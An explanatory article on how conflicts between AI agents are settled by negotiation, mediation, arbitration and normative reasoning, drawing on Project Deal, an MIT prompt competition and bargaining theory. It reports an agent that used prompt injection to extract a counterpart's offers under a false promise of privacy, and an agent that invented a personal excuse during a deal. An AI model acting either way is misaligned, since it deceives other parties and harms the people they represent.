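# How conflicts between AI agents are resolved: negotiation, mediation, arbitration and normative reasoning

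## Conflicts between AI agents and four ways to settle them

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to pursue a goal, usually on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. An agent might buy goods for a household, book computing time for a laboratory, or adjust the batteries on an electricity grid. When agents share a market or a machine, their goals or plans can conflict, meaning that no outcome fully satisfies every agent.

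Computer scientists worked on conflicts between agents long before today's language models, and their methods fall into four groups. The agents can bargain with each other (negotiation). A third party can help them or act for them (mediation), or decide for them (arbitration). The agents can also use rules and ethical standards to work out what each should do (normative reasoning).

Suppose a hospital and a weather institute share a computer, and each has an agent that books time on it. Both agents want the hour from nine to ten on Monday, the hospital's to analyse scans and the institute's to run a forecast. That hour is worth 10 points to the hospital and 6 to the institute. Both also have quieter hours booked later in the week. Each of those is worth 2 points to the hospital and 3 to the institute, which always has long simulations waiting. If both agents claim Monday's hour and neither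 gives way, the booking software cancels both claims and the hour goes unused.

### How conflicts arise

The most obvious cause of conflict is incompatible goals. The hospital needs its results before the morning's operations, the institute needs its forecast by ten, and the machine can run only one job at a time. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that agents can conflict even when each serves its own principal faithfully, because the principals' interests diverge.

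Agents' goals are often incompatible only because a resource is scarce. Two agents that need the same machine, for example, would not conflict if there were a second one. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which groups of language-model agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the best of the fifteen models tested kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases. Those models are now old, so the figure is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a measure of current agents. *Multi-Level Conflict in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wagner, Shapiro and colleagues, 1999) adds linked tasks as a source of conflict, where one agent needs a result from another by a certain time, while the other needs a resource that the first one holds.

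Agents with different information can also clash. If the institute's agent works from last week's calendar, it may book an hour that the hospital has already taken. Khalil, Abdel-Aziz and colleagues (2014), in *Intelligent Techniques for Resolving Conflicts of Knowledge in Multi-Agent Decision Support Systems*, observe that this happens even to agents that are trying to coordinate, since none of them has a complete and current view of the system. They also describe a conflict over authority, in which each party considers itself the proper manager of the system's knowledge. On the shared computer, the same trouble would follow if the hospital and the computing centre had each given an agent the right to assign Monday's hour. (Network engineers classify conflicts more finely, for instance by whether two controllers adjust the same setting.)

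A conflict of goals differs from a coordination failure, in which agents want the same thing but still get in each other's way. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated a coordination failure with two language models that had to choose how a car should make way for an emergency vehicle. They trained one model on American rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. One message about which side to use would have been enough. Sharing information would not settle who gets Monday's hour, because both agents could know everything about each other and still want it. Hammond and colleagues expect coordination failures to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another, but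 they warn that the results of clashing goals may get worse as capabilities improve.

### Negotiation

In negotiation, the agents exchange offers until they agree or give up, with no third party. Julian, Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues, in *Agreement Technologies for Conflict Resolution*, describe the automated form as an exchange of proposals by software agents on behalf of their users. The hospital's agent might ask for Monday's hour and offer one of its later hours in return. The institute's agent asks for three, and they settle on two. The system that Wagner and colleagues built uses a fixed set of messages, including request, propose, accept, decline and counter-propose. The negotiation ends when every agent involved accepts, when the agents find that no commitment fits their constraints, or when further negotiation is not worth the effort.

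The disagreement outcome is what each agent gets if they don't reach a settlement. Here both get 0 points, because the hour goes unused. The table shows the results if the hospital takes Monday's hour and gives the other agent later hours in exchange.

| Later hours the hospital gives up | Hospital's points | Institute's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
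| 3 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 5 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The bargaining range consists of the settlements that every agent prefers to the disagreement outcome. It includes settlements in which the hospital gives the institute one, two, three or four hours. The institute gains nothing if it receives no hours, and giving five would leave the hospital no better off than disagreement.

A settlement can lie in the bargaining range and still be a poor one. Suppose the institute takes Monday's hour and gives the hospital one later hour. The institute ends with 3 points (6 less 3) and the hospital with 2, so both do better than 0. But if the hospital takes Monday's hour and gives up one later hour, the institute still gets 3 points and the hospital gets 8. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome makes one agent better off without making another worse off. Every row of the table is Pareto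 efficient, but the first deal described here is not. Hammond and colleagues use the word "conflict" only for outcomes that are not Pareto efficient. In the more usual sense, the conflict exists as soon as both agents claim the hour, however well they settle it afterwards.

The hospital could still break the deal, because it gets its hour on Monday, before it has to give up the two later hours it promised. Keeping those hours is worth 4 points to it. If the institute's agent foresees this, it will refuse the deal, and both will be back at 0. A binding commitment prevents this, because the agent either cannot break its promise or faces an enforced penalty for doing so. A penalty of 5 points is enough, because the hospital would then lose more by breaking its promise than by keeping it; a penalty of 3 is too small. Wagner and colleagues also penalize agents for withdrawing from a commitment.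 Their agents can commit to do a task, to finish it by a deadline, not to start it before a given time, or to leave it alone during a given interval. Alternatively, the booking software could transfer all three hours at the same moment, so that no promise is needed.

### Mediation, in two senses

The word "mediator" has two meanings, which come from different fields and give the third party very different powers.

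An advising mediator proposes settlements that the agents may refuse. Mediation between people and companies is similar. According to notes published by the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, UNCITRAL (2021), a mediator helps the parties communicate but cannot impose a solution, and the parties may end the process at any time unless the law says otherwise. On the shared computer, each agent could tell the mediator in confidence what its hours are worth. The mediator would see that the later hours are worth more to the institute than to the hospital, and suggest swapping Monday's hour for two later ones. If either agent declines, the disagreement outcome stands. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026) describes such a mediator for power grids, a program that collects the settings each agent wants, checks where they clash and returns a revised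 compromise.

A third party can help even without proposing a solution. In an experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three agents with conflicting norms tried to agree on a common draft. Without help, the experimenters' agreement score stayed near 5 in two of three runs and only occasionally reached 8 in the third. When another agent summarised the positions and listed the points of dispute, agreement became high and stable. However, three unaided runs are very few, and the score measures how far the agents agreed, not whether the result was good.

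The second meaning of "mediator" comes from game theory. An acting mediator chooses actions for the agents that delegate to it, following a plan published in advance. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drivers who let a navigation system choose their route. The system can coordinate the routes of all those drivers, while other drivers still choose their own.

Suppose the mediator publishes this plan for Monday. If both agents delegate, the mediator books the hour for the hospital and moves two of the hospital's later hours to the institute, which gives each side 6 points. If only one agent delegates, the mediator claims the hour for that agent. An agent that stays out while the other delegates gets 0 whether it claims the hour, which cancels both claims, or leaves it alone, so it does better to delegate. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023)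 uses the term "mediated equilibrium" for a plan under which no agent gains by being the only one to stay out. Monday's plan still allows some bad results. If the hospital's agent ignores the mediator and claims the hour, the institute's agent gets 0 whatever it does.

Agents decide to join based on the mediator's published plan, so keeping the plan secret would defeat its purpose. The mediator must also control the bookings of the agents that join. Otherwise, an agent could delegate and still claim the hour itself, which would undo the arrangement.

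Some game theorists use "mediator" for something that advises players rather than acts for them. In *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015), the mediator only recommends actions, and players may decline to use it.

### Arbitration

In arbitration, a third party makes a decision that binds the agents. Khalil and colleagues use this to distinguish arbitration from mediation, and add that an arbitrator usually has more authority, more complete knowledge and more ability to search for solutions than the agents in the dispute. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), which offers arbitration for commercial disputes, says it can take place only if both parties have agreed to it, and that neither can then withdraw on its own. Inside a single system there may be no such consent, because the operator can install an arbitrator.

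Suppose the arbitrator awards Monday's hour to the hospital, so the hospital's agent gets 10 points and the institute's agent gets 0. The institute's agent would have had no reason to agree to this as a deal, since it gains nothing over the disagreement outcome. An arbitrator can therefore reach results outside the bargaining range. For the same reason, the losing agent has an incentive to evade the award, so the award has to be enforced.

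An award can also be wasteful. If the arbitrator gives the hour to the institute, the hospital gets 0 points and the institute gets 6, although a trade that gives 6 to each was available. An arbitrator with power over only Monday's hour cannot order that trade. The agents can still improve on the award by bargaining afterwards. If the hospital gives the institute three later hours in exchange for Monday's, the hospital ends up with 4 points and the institute with 9. The award is now the disagreement outcome, so the institute bargains from 6 points instead of 0.

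### Norms and normative reasoning

A norm is a rule that states what an agent must do (an obligation), must not do (a prohibition) or may do (a permission). A prohibition is an obligation to refrain, and in the simplest sense a permission is the absence of a prohibition. Suppose the shared computer has the norm that urgent medical jobs take precedence. If the scans are urgent, the institute's agent is obliged to release Monday's hour, and the agents score 10 and 0 without bargaining. Another norm prohibits agents from marking routine jobs as urgent. When no urgent job is waiting, the institute's agent is permitted to run its forecast.

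Normative reasoning means working out what to do from norms, values or ethical standards, including when they clash. It can settle a conflict with no third party and hardly any conversation. Wagner and colleagues mention conventions such as giving way to the agent on the right, or letting the agent with the fewest commitments change its plans. The reasoning becomes harder in a norm conflict, when an agent cannot follow all its norms at once. If a second norm obliges the institute to issue storm warnings by ten, and a storm is coming, its agent cannot both release the hour and send the warning, so it needs some way of ranking the two norms.

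The wording of norms also causes trouble. For example, someone has to decide whether a scan that the surgeon wants by noon counts as "urgent". *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) lists how to turn norms written in ordinary language into structured representations that AI systems can reason about and reliably follow as an open research question.

Normative reasoning can also work inside the other three approaches by supplying an ethical standard, a general test for judging outcomes, to choose among settlements. All the rows of the table are Pareto efficient, so efficiency alone cannot determine the choice. Within the bargaining range, total benefit is greatest with a payment of four later hours, which leaves the hospital with 2 points and the institute with 12. The worst-off agent does best with a payment of two hours, which leaves each with 6 points. An advising mediator could propose either settlement,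 an acting mediator could include either in its plan, an arbitrator with power over all the hours could order either, and the agents themselves could adopt one of the standards before negotiating. Applying either standard means adding or comparing the agents' points, so someone must first defend the assumption that a point means the same to a hospital as to a weather institute.

### Questions for comparing the approaches

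Four sets of questions make it possible to compare procedures as different as a haggle and a court.

- What must the agents know, disclose and consent to? Disclosure carries a risk. If the institute's agent learns that Monday's hour is worth 10 points to the hospital, it can hold out for four later hours and leave the hospital with 2. An advising mediator may need those same figures to find a good swap, which is one reason for confidentiality. An acting mediator may need to hear only whether an agent is joining, provided that whoever wrote its plan knew roughly what the hours were worth. Consent differs as well: in negotiation the agents accept a particular result, whereas an agent that delegates or goes to arbitration accepts a procedure before it knows how the matter will end.

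- What must the third party know, and what power and neutrality does it need? *Robust Mediators in Large Games* distinguishes a strong mediator, to which the players that join cannot misstate their private characteristics, from a weak one, to which they can. On the shared computer the difference is whether the third party can check that the scans are urgent. As for neutrality, UNCITRAL's notes say that a mediator should normally have no interest in the outcome and should disclose anything that casts doubt on its impartiality. They add that many jurisdictions bar a mediator from later acting as arbitrator in the same dispute unless the parties agree. The rule makes sense, since a party will hardly tell a mediator the least it would accept if the same person may later rule on the case. When the third party is a program, these concerns extend to whoever wrote it and whoever pays for it.

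- What enforces the result? National courts enforce international arbitral awards under the New York Convention, which WIPO says has more than 165 member states, and the Singapore Convention provides a similar route for settlements that companies reach through mediation. Between two programs the enforcement may be a penalty, a deposit, or booking software that accepts no other schedule. Sometimes nothing enforces the result except each agent's own interest in keeping to it.

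- How good was the result, and by what standard? The least one can ask is whether each agent did better than the disagreement outcome. Then come Pareto efficiency, the total benefit, the position of the worst-off agent, compliance with the norms that applied, and the time and money the procedure used up. These tests can disagree about the same case. An award of Monday's hour to the hospital is Pareto efficient and complies with the norm on urgent medical jobs, yet it leaves the institute no better off than if the machine had stood idle.

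## Negotiation: agents that bargained for people in Project Deal and the MIT competition

The hospital's agent and the institute's agent had only a few hours of machine time to trade, and each had its principal's valuation of every hour. An agent that bargains for a person usually has to find out what its principal wants, find someone to deal with, and haggle in ordinary language. Two recent experiments had language-model agents do this without a third party. Project Deal was a market for the belongings of 69 office workers. In the MIT competition, agents held some 180,000 negotiations, each agent following instructions that a different person had written.

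### A market for real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long classified-ads market in which AI agents traded for 69 volunteers from the company's San Francisco staff. In December 2025 Claude, Anthropic's language model, interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave. Their answers went into the agent's standing instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend. Afterwards, Anthropic gave each volunteer a gift card for $100 plus what their agent had earned, minus what it had spent.

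The agents negotiated on Slack, the office's messaging platform. Software picked them in random order, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer on someone else's, or close a deal. They communicated only in natural language, whereas Wagner and colleagues gave their agents a fixed set of message types. No one approved the deals, and once trading began, the agents could not ask their principals questions. Anthropic does not recommend this arrangement outside an experiment.

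One negotiation was over a folding bicycle about ten years old. The seller's agent asked for around $75. The buyer's agent had been told by its principal to talk like a cowboy down on his luck. It mentioned the repairs the bicycle needed and offered $55. The seller's agent suggested $65, and the buyer's agent accepted.

The market ran four times in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two of the markets, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, represented everybody. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one market's deals were carried out, and the participants learned which market it was after they had answered a survey about all four. It was an all-Opus market, where the agents made 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total. The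 owners then met and handed over the goods.

### Unequal models, unequal deals

Because participants were assigned a model at random in the mixed markets, Anthropic could compare how the same person fared with each. Participants completed about two more deals when Opus represented them. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median item cost $12, so each difference is about a fifth of a typical price. Haiku sold a bicycle for $38 that Opus sold to the same buyer for $65. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and several bidders pushed the price up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 for it and came down to $35.

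The price differences are less certain than the difference in the number of deals, because they are based on the 782 sales across the four markets, in which the agents chose their own trading partners. Anthropic acknowledges that the figures may overstate Opus's bargaining advantage if it was also better at spotting good opportunities. This distinction may not matter to a principal, who ends up with less money whether the agent haggled badly or picked the wrong buyer.

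The participants hardly noticed when they had a weaker agent. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's deals and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily arise by chance. These people could see the results of all four markets when they answered. An ordinary customer would see only one set of deals and would have even less chance of spotting a weak agent.

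The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that made their agents, and they were trading with colleagues for small sums. Their favorable reactions, including the 46% who said they would pay for such a service, are therefore a poor guide to how strangers would react. The comparison between the models is less affected, since both served the same group of people. Even so, a stronger model may not always bargain better. *LLM Rationalis?* compared human negotiators with four large language models in haggling under set conditions, and found no improvement in bargaining with better models. Agents in Project Deal also had to search a crowded market and play bidders off against each other, and a stronger model's advantage may come from those tasks.

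### A competition between prompts

While Project Deal varied the model, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) varied the prompt, the written instructions that tell an agent how to behave. The researchers ran their competition from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with 278 participants. All the agents used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

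In a preliminary round, 254 agents negotiated the price of a used table. The final had 197 agents and three exercises: the price of a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. In both rounds, every agent met every other agent twice, once in each role, such as landlord and tenant. Each finalist therefore took part in 392 negotiations per exercise. The two rounds included 180,098 negotiations in total.

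In the furniture exercises the only issue was price, so every dollar one agent gained cost the other a dollar. Each agent knew its alternative if talks failed, such as buying from a used-furniture shop, and its score was the difference between that alternative and the agreed price. The contracts covered several issues that mattered more to one side than to the other, so agents could gain by giving way on what mattered less to them in return for what mattered more. Negotiation researchers call this logrolling. An agent could earn up to 3,500 points from a contract and received 500 without an agreement.

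Vaccaro and colleagues then measured each prompt's warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy with the other side's needs, and its dominance, meaning firm advocacy of one's own needs. A prompt could score high on both. Another language model, GPT-4.5, rated every prompt from 0 to 100 on each trait. One of the researchers rated a fifth of the prompts as a check, and the two sets of ratings agreed well.

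The table shows how much more or less an agent earned for itself, on average, if its prompt was 50 points warmer. Each figure is the researchers' estimate for one point of warmth, multiplied by 50.

| Exercise | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Effect of warmth, all negotiations | Effect of warmth, completed deals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | 75% | +$6 | −$6 |
| Used chair | 68% | +$3 | −$1 (not significant) |
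| Employment contract | 69% | +112 points | −33 points |
| Rental contract | 63% | +226 points | −90 points |

Warm agents earned more overall because they reached agreement more often, but they tended to get the smaller share of each deal. An agent called Mr. Nice Guy, which scored 95 for warmth and 20 for dominance, offered a chair for $100. The buyer's agent replied that a similar chair cost $120 at a local shop. A tougher seller would have held firm, but Mr. Nice Guy went down to $90, then $85, and sold for $80.

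Dominance was instead associated with better results in completed deals, though this pattern was less consistent. A dominance score 50 points higher was associated with an extra $4 on a completed chair sale and an extra 28 points on a completed employment contract, but with no clear difference in completed deals for the table or the rental contract. Dominance had no clear effect on the chance of agreement in any exercise.

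Warm agents also created more value, meaning that the two sides' points added up to more. Nearly all the difference in value between agents came from how often they closed a deal, rather than from skill at trading across issues. A completed rental contract was worth about 5,450 points to the pair on average, and a failed negotiation 1,000. At those values, an agent that reached a deal 39% of the time, the lowest rate among the finalists, would create about 2,740 points per negotiation. One that did so 87% of the time, the highest rate, would create about 4,870. The actual range was 2,708 to 4,891. Among completed contracts, warmth had no significant effect on the total.

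Agents were also more satisfied with warm counterparts, but mainly because they reached deals with them more often. After a completed deal, their ratings were close to 5.7 whatever the other agent's style. These ratings came from language models, although in a separate check, models' ratings of negotiations correlated fairly well with the human participants' own (0.58, where 1 is a perfect match). In Project Deal, human participants gave nearly identical ratings to deals at quite different prices. In both experiments, then, satisfaction was a poor measure of how well an agent did for its principal.

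MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the university's announcement of the study's publication in *PNAS*, describes an agent called The Art of the Deal that was instructed to use ruthless tactics and disregard fairness. Other agents kept walking away from it, so it struggled to earn much. Another agent, Therapist 2.0, was instructed to build rapport as a therapist would and use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. It did well on all the main measures.

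Before every negotiation, the overall winner, NegoMate, worked out its goals, how much each issue mattered and when to walk away, and it hid this reasoning from the other side. Another agent, Inject+Voss, relied on prompt injection, which means inserting text that a language model will mistake for its operator's instructions. It asked the other agent to list its offers from first to last, assured it that the answers would stay private, and then used them to bargain. This made it one of the best at claiming value, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that its counterparts were among the least satisfied in the competition.

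The effects of warmth and dominance are averages over thousands of negotiations. Together the two traits explain at most about 1% of the variation in what an agent earned from one negotiation to the next. The effects are also hard to separate from other instructions, because entrants wrote their own prompts. A person who writes a warm prompt may also tell the agent to settle quickly, and the effect of that instruction would then look like an effect of warmth.

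*Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026), a follow-up by two of the researchers, proposes a way around this. Experimenters would set each agent's warmth and dominance themselves, in small steps, and pair every combination with every other. They could then see, for example, whether a warm and dominant agent does better against a submissive counterpart than against another dominant one. The article sets out a research programme and reports no new experiment. Vaccaro and Curhan warn that raising warmth from 60 to 70 may not change behaviour as much as raising it from 70 to 80, and that results may depend on the model.

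### Why instructions mattered in one experiment and not the other

Some participants in Project Deal also asked their agents to negotiate in a particular style. One wanted his agent to be nice because it would be dealing with his coworkers, while another told his to negotiate hard and open with very low offers. Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether an item sold or what a buyer paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions did get about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After accounting for their higher asking prices, the difference shrank to around $1 and was no longer significant.

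The results conflict less than they seem to, because Project Deal was too small to rule out a useful effect from aggressive instructions. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated 56 cents more than others, but by the usual 95% standard, the true figure could be anything from a saving of about $3 to an extra cost of about $4.50. A saving of $3 would exceed the $2.45 that buyers gained from having Opus instead of Haiku. The experiment therefore does not show that instructions, unlike the choice of model, make no difference.

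Vaccaro and colleagues also designed the competition to make prompts matter. Every agent's instructions began by telling it to pretend that it had never learned anything about negotiation and was "a clean slate", because in trials this made agents follow their prompts more closely. They chose the model partly for the same reason. Project Deal's agents had no such instruction, so Claude may have kept more of its usual manner when asked to be tough. Entrants in the competition also had time to test their prompts against other agents and often wrote detailed tactics, while participants in Project Deal answered a question in a short interview.

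The two experiments also tested different things. The competition's clearest finding was about warmth and the chance of reaching a deal. Project Deal compared people who asked their agents to be aggressive with people who didn't, in a market where a seller could turn to another buyer when talks failed. Giving the same detailed prompts to several models would show how much the prompts and the models each contribute. Anthropic notes that its result is in tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies affect how well their agents perform.

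### How two agents might divide the gains

The bicycle deal followed a pattern economists call alternating offers, in which one side proposes a price and the other accepts or makes a counteroffer. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out what two perfectly rational bargainers would do if each knew everything about the other and both lost something by delaying.

Suppose a desk is worth $40 to its seller and $90 to a buyer, so there is $50 to divide. The seller makes the first offer, and each round of delay cuts the value of a deal by 10% for both sides. Let x be the share of the $50 that goes to whoever is making the offer. If the buyer refuses, it makes the next offer and can expect the share x, which is worth only 0.9x to it now. The seller therefore offers the buyer exactly 0.9x and keeps the rest:

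x = 1 − 0.9x, so x = 1 ÷ 1.9, or about 0.53.

The buyer immediately accepts a price of about $66, which gives the seller about $26 of the $50. If delay costs the buyer 20% per round instead of 10%, the seller's share rises to 71% and the price to about $76, because greater patience relative to the buyer gives the seller more bargaining power.

A program does not tire of haggling, so its patience depends on its principal's deadline and the information it has about that deadline. If a buyer needs a desk by Friday, the buyer's agent is in a weak position if the seller's agent finds out. Language models may not respond to such pressures as the theory predicts. The four models in *LLM Rationalis?* tended to fix on points at the extremes of the bargaining range, regardless of their leverage.

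If both sides are equally patient and the cost of each delay becomes very small, the split in Rubinstein's model approaches half and half. That is also the answer given by the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Nash set aside the question of who says what and when. He asked which outcome would satisfy four conditions:

- It should be Pareto efficient.
- If the two agents are in identical positions, they should gain equally.
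- The answer should not depend on the units in which either agent measures its own benefit.
- Removing options that the agents would not have chosen anyway should not change the answer.

Only one rule satisfies all four. Take each agent's gain over its disagreement outcome, multiply the two gains together, and choose the outcome with the largest product. (The proof assumes that the agents can also agree on lotteries between outcomes.)

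The rule favours trades across issues. Suppose agents A and B are settling two issues, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. A values the first issue at 8 points and the second at 2. B values them at 3 and 7. If they split each issue evenly, each agent gets 5 points and the product is 25. If A gets the first issue and B the second, A has 8 points and B has 7, for a product of 56. Both do better than with an even split, and no other division of the two issues gives a larger product.

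Multiplying gains, unlike adding them, gives the same result whatever units each agent uses. If B counted in units ten times smaller, its 7 points would become 70, but the trade would still have the largest product. In a sum, B's points would now far outweigh A's. The Nash solution therefore doesn't depend on whether a point means the same to a hospital as to a weather institute, a question raised in the first section. It doesn't always agree with other standards of fairness. To do the best for the worst-off agent, for example, A would give B one-eleventh of the first issue, leaving both with about 7.3 points.

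The rule can also produce a tie, as it does in the dispute over Monday's hour when the agents can trade only whole hours. If the hospital gives up two later hours, each agent gains 6 points, and the product is 36. If it gives up three, the gains are 4 and 9, and the product is again 36. The agents would still have to choose between these two deals. If they could split an hour, the rule would have the hospital give up two and a half hours, for a product of 37.5.

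### Why a worthwhile deal can fail

To use Nash's rule, someone has to know what each outcome is worth to both sides. But disclosing this weakens an agent's position, so a buyer's agent will understate the most its principal would pay, and a seller's agent will overstate the least its principal would accept. As a result, they can lose a deal that would have suited both sides.

The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under certain conditions, no way of bargaining can prevent this entirely. They considered one buyer and one seller with a single item that cannot be divided, and assumed the following:

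- Each side knows what the item is worth to itself, but knows only the range and the likelihood of the other side's possible values.
- The two values are independent of each other and can fall anywhere within their ranges. The ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure in advance that a sale makes sense.
- Both sides try to maximise their expected gain in money and will misstate their values if it pays.
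- Either side may refuse to take part if it expects to lose, and nobody outside the deal adds money.

No procedure then ensures that the item is sold if and only if the buyer values it more than the seller does.

Suppose a buyer and a seller each value a camera at somewhere from $0 to $100, with every amount equally likely. Their agents name prices at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. The seller asks for $25 plus two-thirds of its value, and the buyer offers about $8.33 plus two-thirds of its value.

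If the camera is instead worth $45 to the seller and $60 to the buyer, the seller asks for $55 and the buyer offers about $48. There is no sale, although one would have produced a gain of $15. With these strategies, the agents trade only when the camera is worth at least $25 more to the buyer than to the seller, so they miss 44% of the worthwhile sales. These are the sales with the least to gain, so the agents still capture 84% of the possible gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure does better on average in this example.

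The theorem also applies to a mediator if the agents are free to refuse and the mediator has to rely on the values they report. Verifying those values, paying a subsidy, or requiring the agents to take part can help. A market with many buyers and sellers, such as Project Deal's, also helps, because an agent that exaggerates may lose the sale to a competitor.

Prompt injection like Inject+Voss's also removes the secrecy, but at the victim's expense. If a seller's agent extracts the buyer's limit this way, the worthwhile sale goes through, but the buyer gains almost nothing.

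Hidden values probably explain only some of the failed negotiations in the MIT competition. More than a third of the rental negotiations ended without a contract, although a contract was worth over five times as much to the pair as no deal. All the finalists faced the same exercise and opponents, yet some reached a deal more than twice as often as others. Much of the loss must therefore have come from how the agents bargained, which a better prompt or model could improve.

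### What agents need in order to bargain well

An agent first needs to know what its principal wants, and a short interview leaves gaps. One participant in Project Deal received a snowboard identical to one he already owned, because his agent had judged his taste correctly but did not know he had the snowboard. These gaps matter more when a deal covers several issues, because an agent cannot give up a less important issue for a more important one unless it knows which its principal cares about more. Agents that bargain in pairs over generators and batteries, as some do in the power-grid experiment described later, also need to know these priorities.

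The agent also needs authority to commit its principal. Project Deal's agents had complete authority within a budget of $100, which is reasonable when the worst outcome is an unneeded purchase, such as a second snowboard. For larger sums, a principal could set a spending limit or insist on approving the final terms. If approval is required, though, the other side can no longer rely on an agent's acceptance. Approval would also have caught some odd behaviour. While two agents were arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, one of them blamed a delay on being busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The day with the dog went ahead, but in a more serious negotiation an agent could invent a promise in the same way.

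Comparable skill matters because no third party corrects a lopsided deal. Both sides agreed to the $38 bicycle sale and may have been better off for it, but the seller got $27 less than with the stronger agent. If better agents cost more, people with less money will tend to get worse deals, and the ratings in Project Deal suggest that many won't realise it. A marketplace could reduce the problem by giving everyone the same model, as the all-Opus markets did, or by publishing recent prices so that people can see what similar goods have sold for. Agents on the same model could still have different prompts, and the MIT competition shows how much their results can differ.

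Finally, something has to make the agents' principals keep the deal. In Project Deal, the traders were colleagues, and their employer settled the money through the gift cards. The MIT competition needed no enforcement because nobody had a real chair to deliver. Strangers would need some protection, such as a payment service that holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. If one side still breaks the agreement, the other needs a remedy such as those discussed in the section on arbitrating agents' contracts.

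## Mediation by proposal: programs that suggest a settlement

Two agents can bargain well and still fail to agree because neither knows of a deal that would suit both. An advising mediator can look for such a deal and propose it, and the agents remain free to refuse. Such programs predate language models. *Dispute Mediation* describes one that finds compromises by combining similar past cases with calculations of what each outcome is worth to the parties. *Dispute Resolution Using Argumentation-Based Mediation* (Trescak, Sierra and colleagues, 2014) presents a mediator that also gives the agents arguments for its proposals.

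### One nail for a picture and a mirror

In their example, one agent has a hammer and a screw and wants to hang a picture, and another has a nail and wants to hang a mirror. Each believes that it needs a hammer and a nail, but there is only one nail. Every deal they can think of leaves one of them with nothing on the wall, so as far as they know, the bargaining range is empty.

The mediator has a screwdriver, and it also knows that a screw will hold a mirror. It may know much else from earlier cases.

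Trescak and colleagues write each agent's beliefs and intentions as logical formulas, which the other agent cannot see. Each agent also rates its possessions from 0 to 1 by how much it needs them. The hammer, nail, picture and mirror all rate 1, and the screw rates 0.

In the first round, the agents tell the mediator only their goals. The mediator doesn't yet know what they own, so it cannot put together a settlement. In the second round, they list their possessions. (A cautious agent could reveal one item per round, starting with the one it needs least.) The mediator then proposes three transfers:

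1. The picture agent gives its screw to the mirror agent.
2. The mediator gives its screwdriver to the mirror agent.
3. The mirror agent gives its nail to the picture agent.

Each transfer comes with an argument, meaning a consistent set of premises that together imply the conclusion and include nothing unnecessary. In the argument for the first transfer, the mirror agent intends to hang a mirror, and anyone with a mirror, a screw and a screwdriver can do so. The mirror agent therefore has reason to want a screw, and since the picture agent has one, the mirror agent should ask for it.

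At the start, the mirror agent would have refused to give up its nail because its only plan required it. Now it has a second plan that doesn't use the nail, and the agents' rules require them to give away what they don't need when another agent asks. The mediator changed what the mirror agent would accept by changing its beliefs about how to reach its goal, without changing the goal itself.

If both agents reject a proposal, the mediator records their reasons and tries again. If only one rejects it, they negotiate changes to it, and the mediator starts another round if they can't agree.

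### No guarantee of a settlement

Trescak and colleagues prove no theorem about finding a settlement. They specify only when the procedure stops. It succeeds when both agents accept, and it fails when the mediator has no proposal and the agents have nothing new to tell it. The derivation in the example does show that the three transfers follow from the stated rules, but those rules assume a great deal:

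- The agents believe whatever the mediator tells them.
- The agents give away anything they don't need, and the mediator gives away anything it has.
- All three use the same terms with the same meanings.
- Nobody tries to sabotage the process.

Without these assumptions, the example can fail in several ways. If the picture agent never mentions its screw, mediation fails even though a settlement exists. If the mediator is mistaken about the screw, the mirror agent gives up a good nail and the mirror falls. A self-interested picture agent would want something for its screw. And once the mirror agent has the screw and the screwdriver, only its good nature makes it hand over the nail. A mediator that acts for the agents, as in the next section, could carry out all three transfers at once.

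Three of the same researchers, Sierra, Lopez de Mantaras and Simoff, later designed a system for agents that hold back information and argue with the mediator. They acknowledge in *The Argumentative Mediator* that full disclosure and ready acceptance are unlikely in most real disputes. In their example, two sisters want the juice of the same orange. One has flu and wants the vitamin C. The other wants the juice for an orange cake and a cocktail to impress a business visitor.

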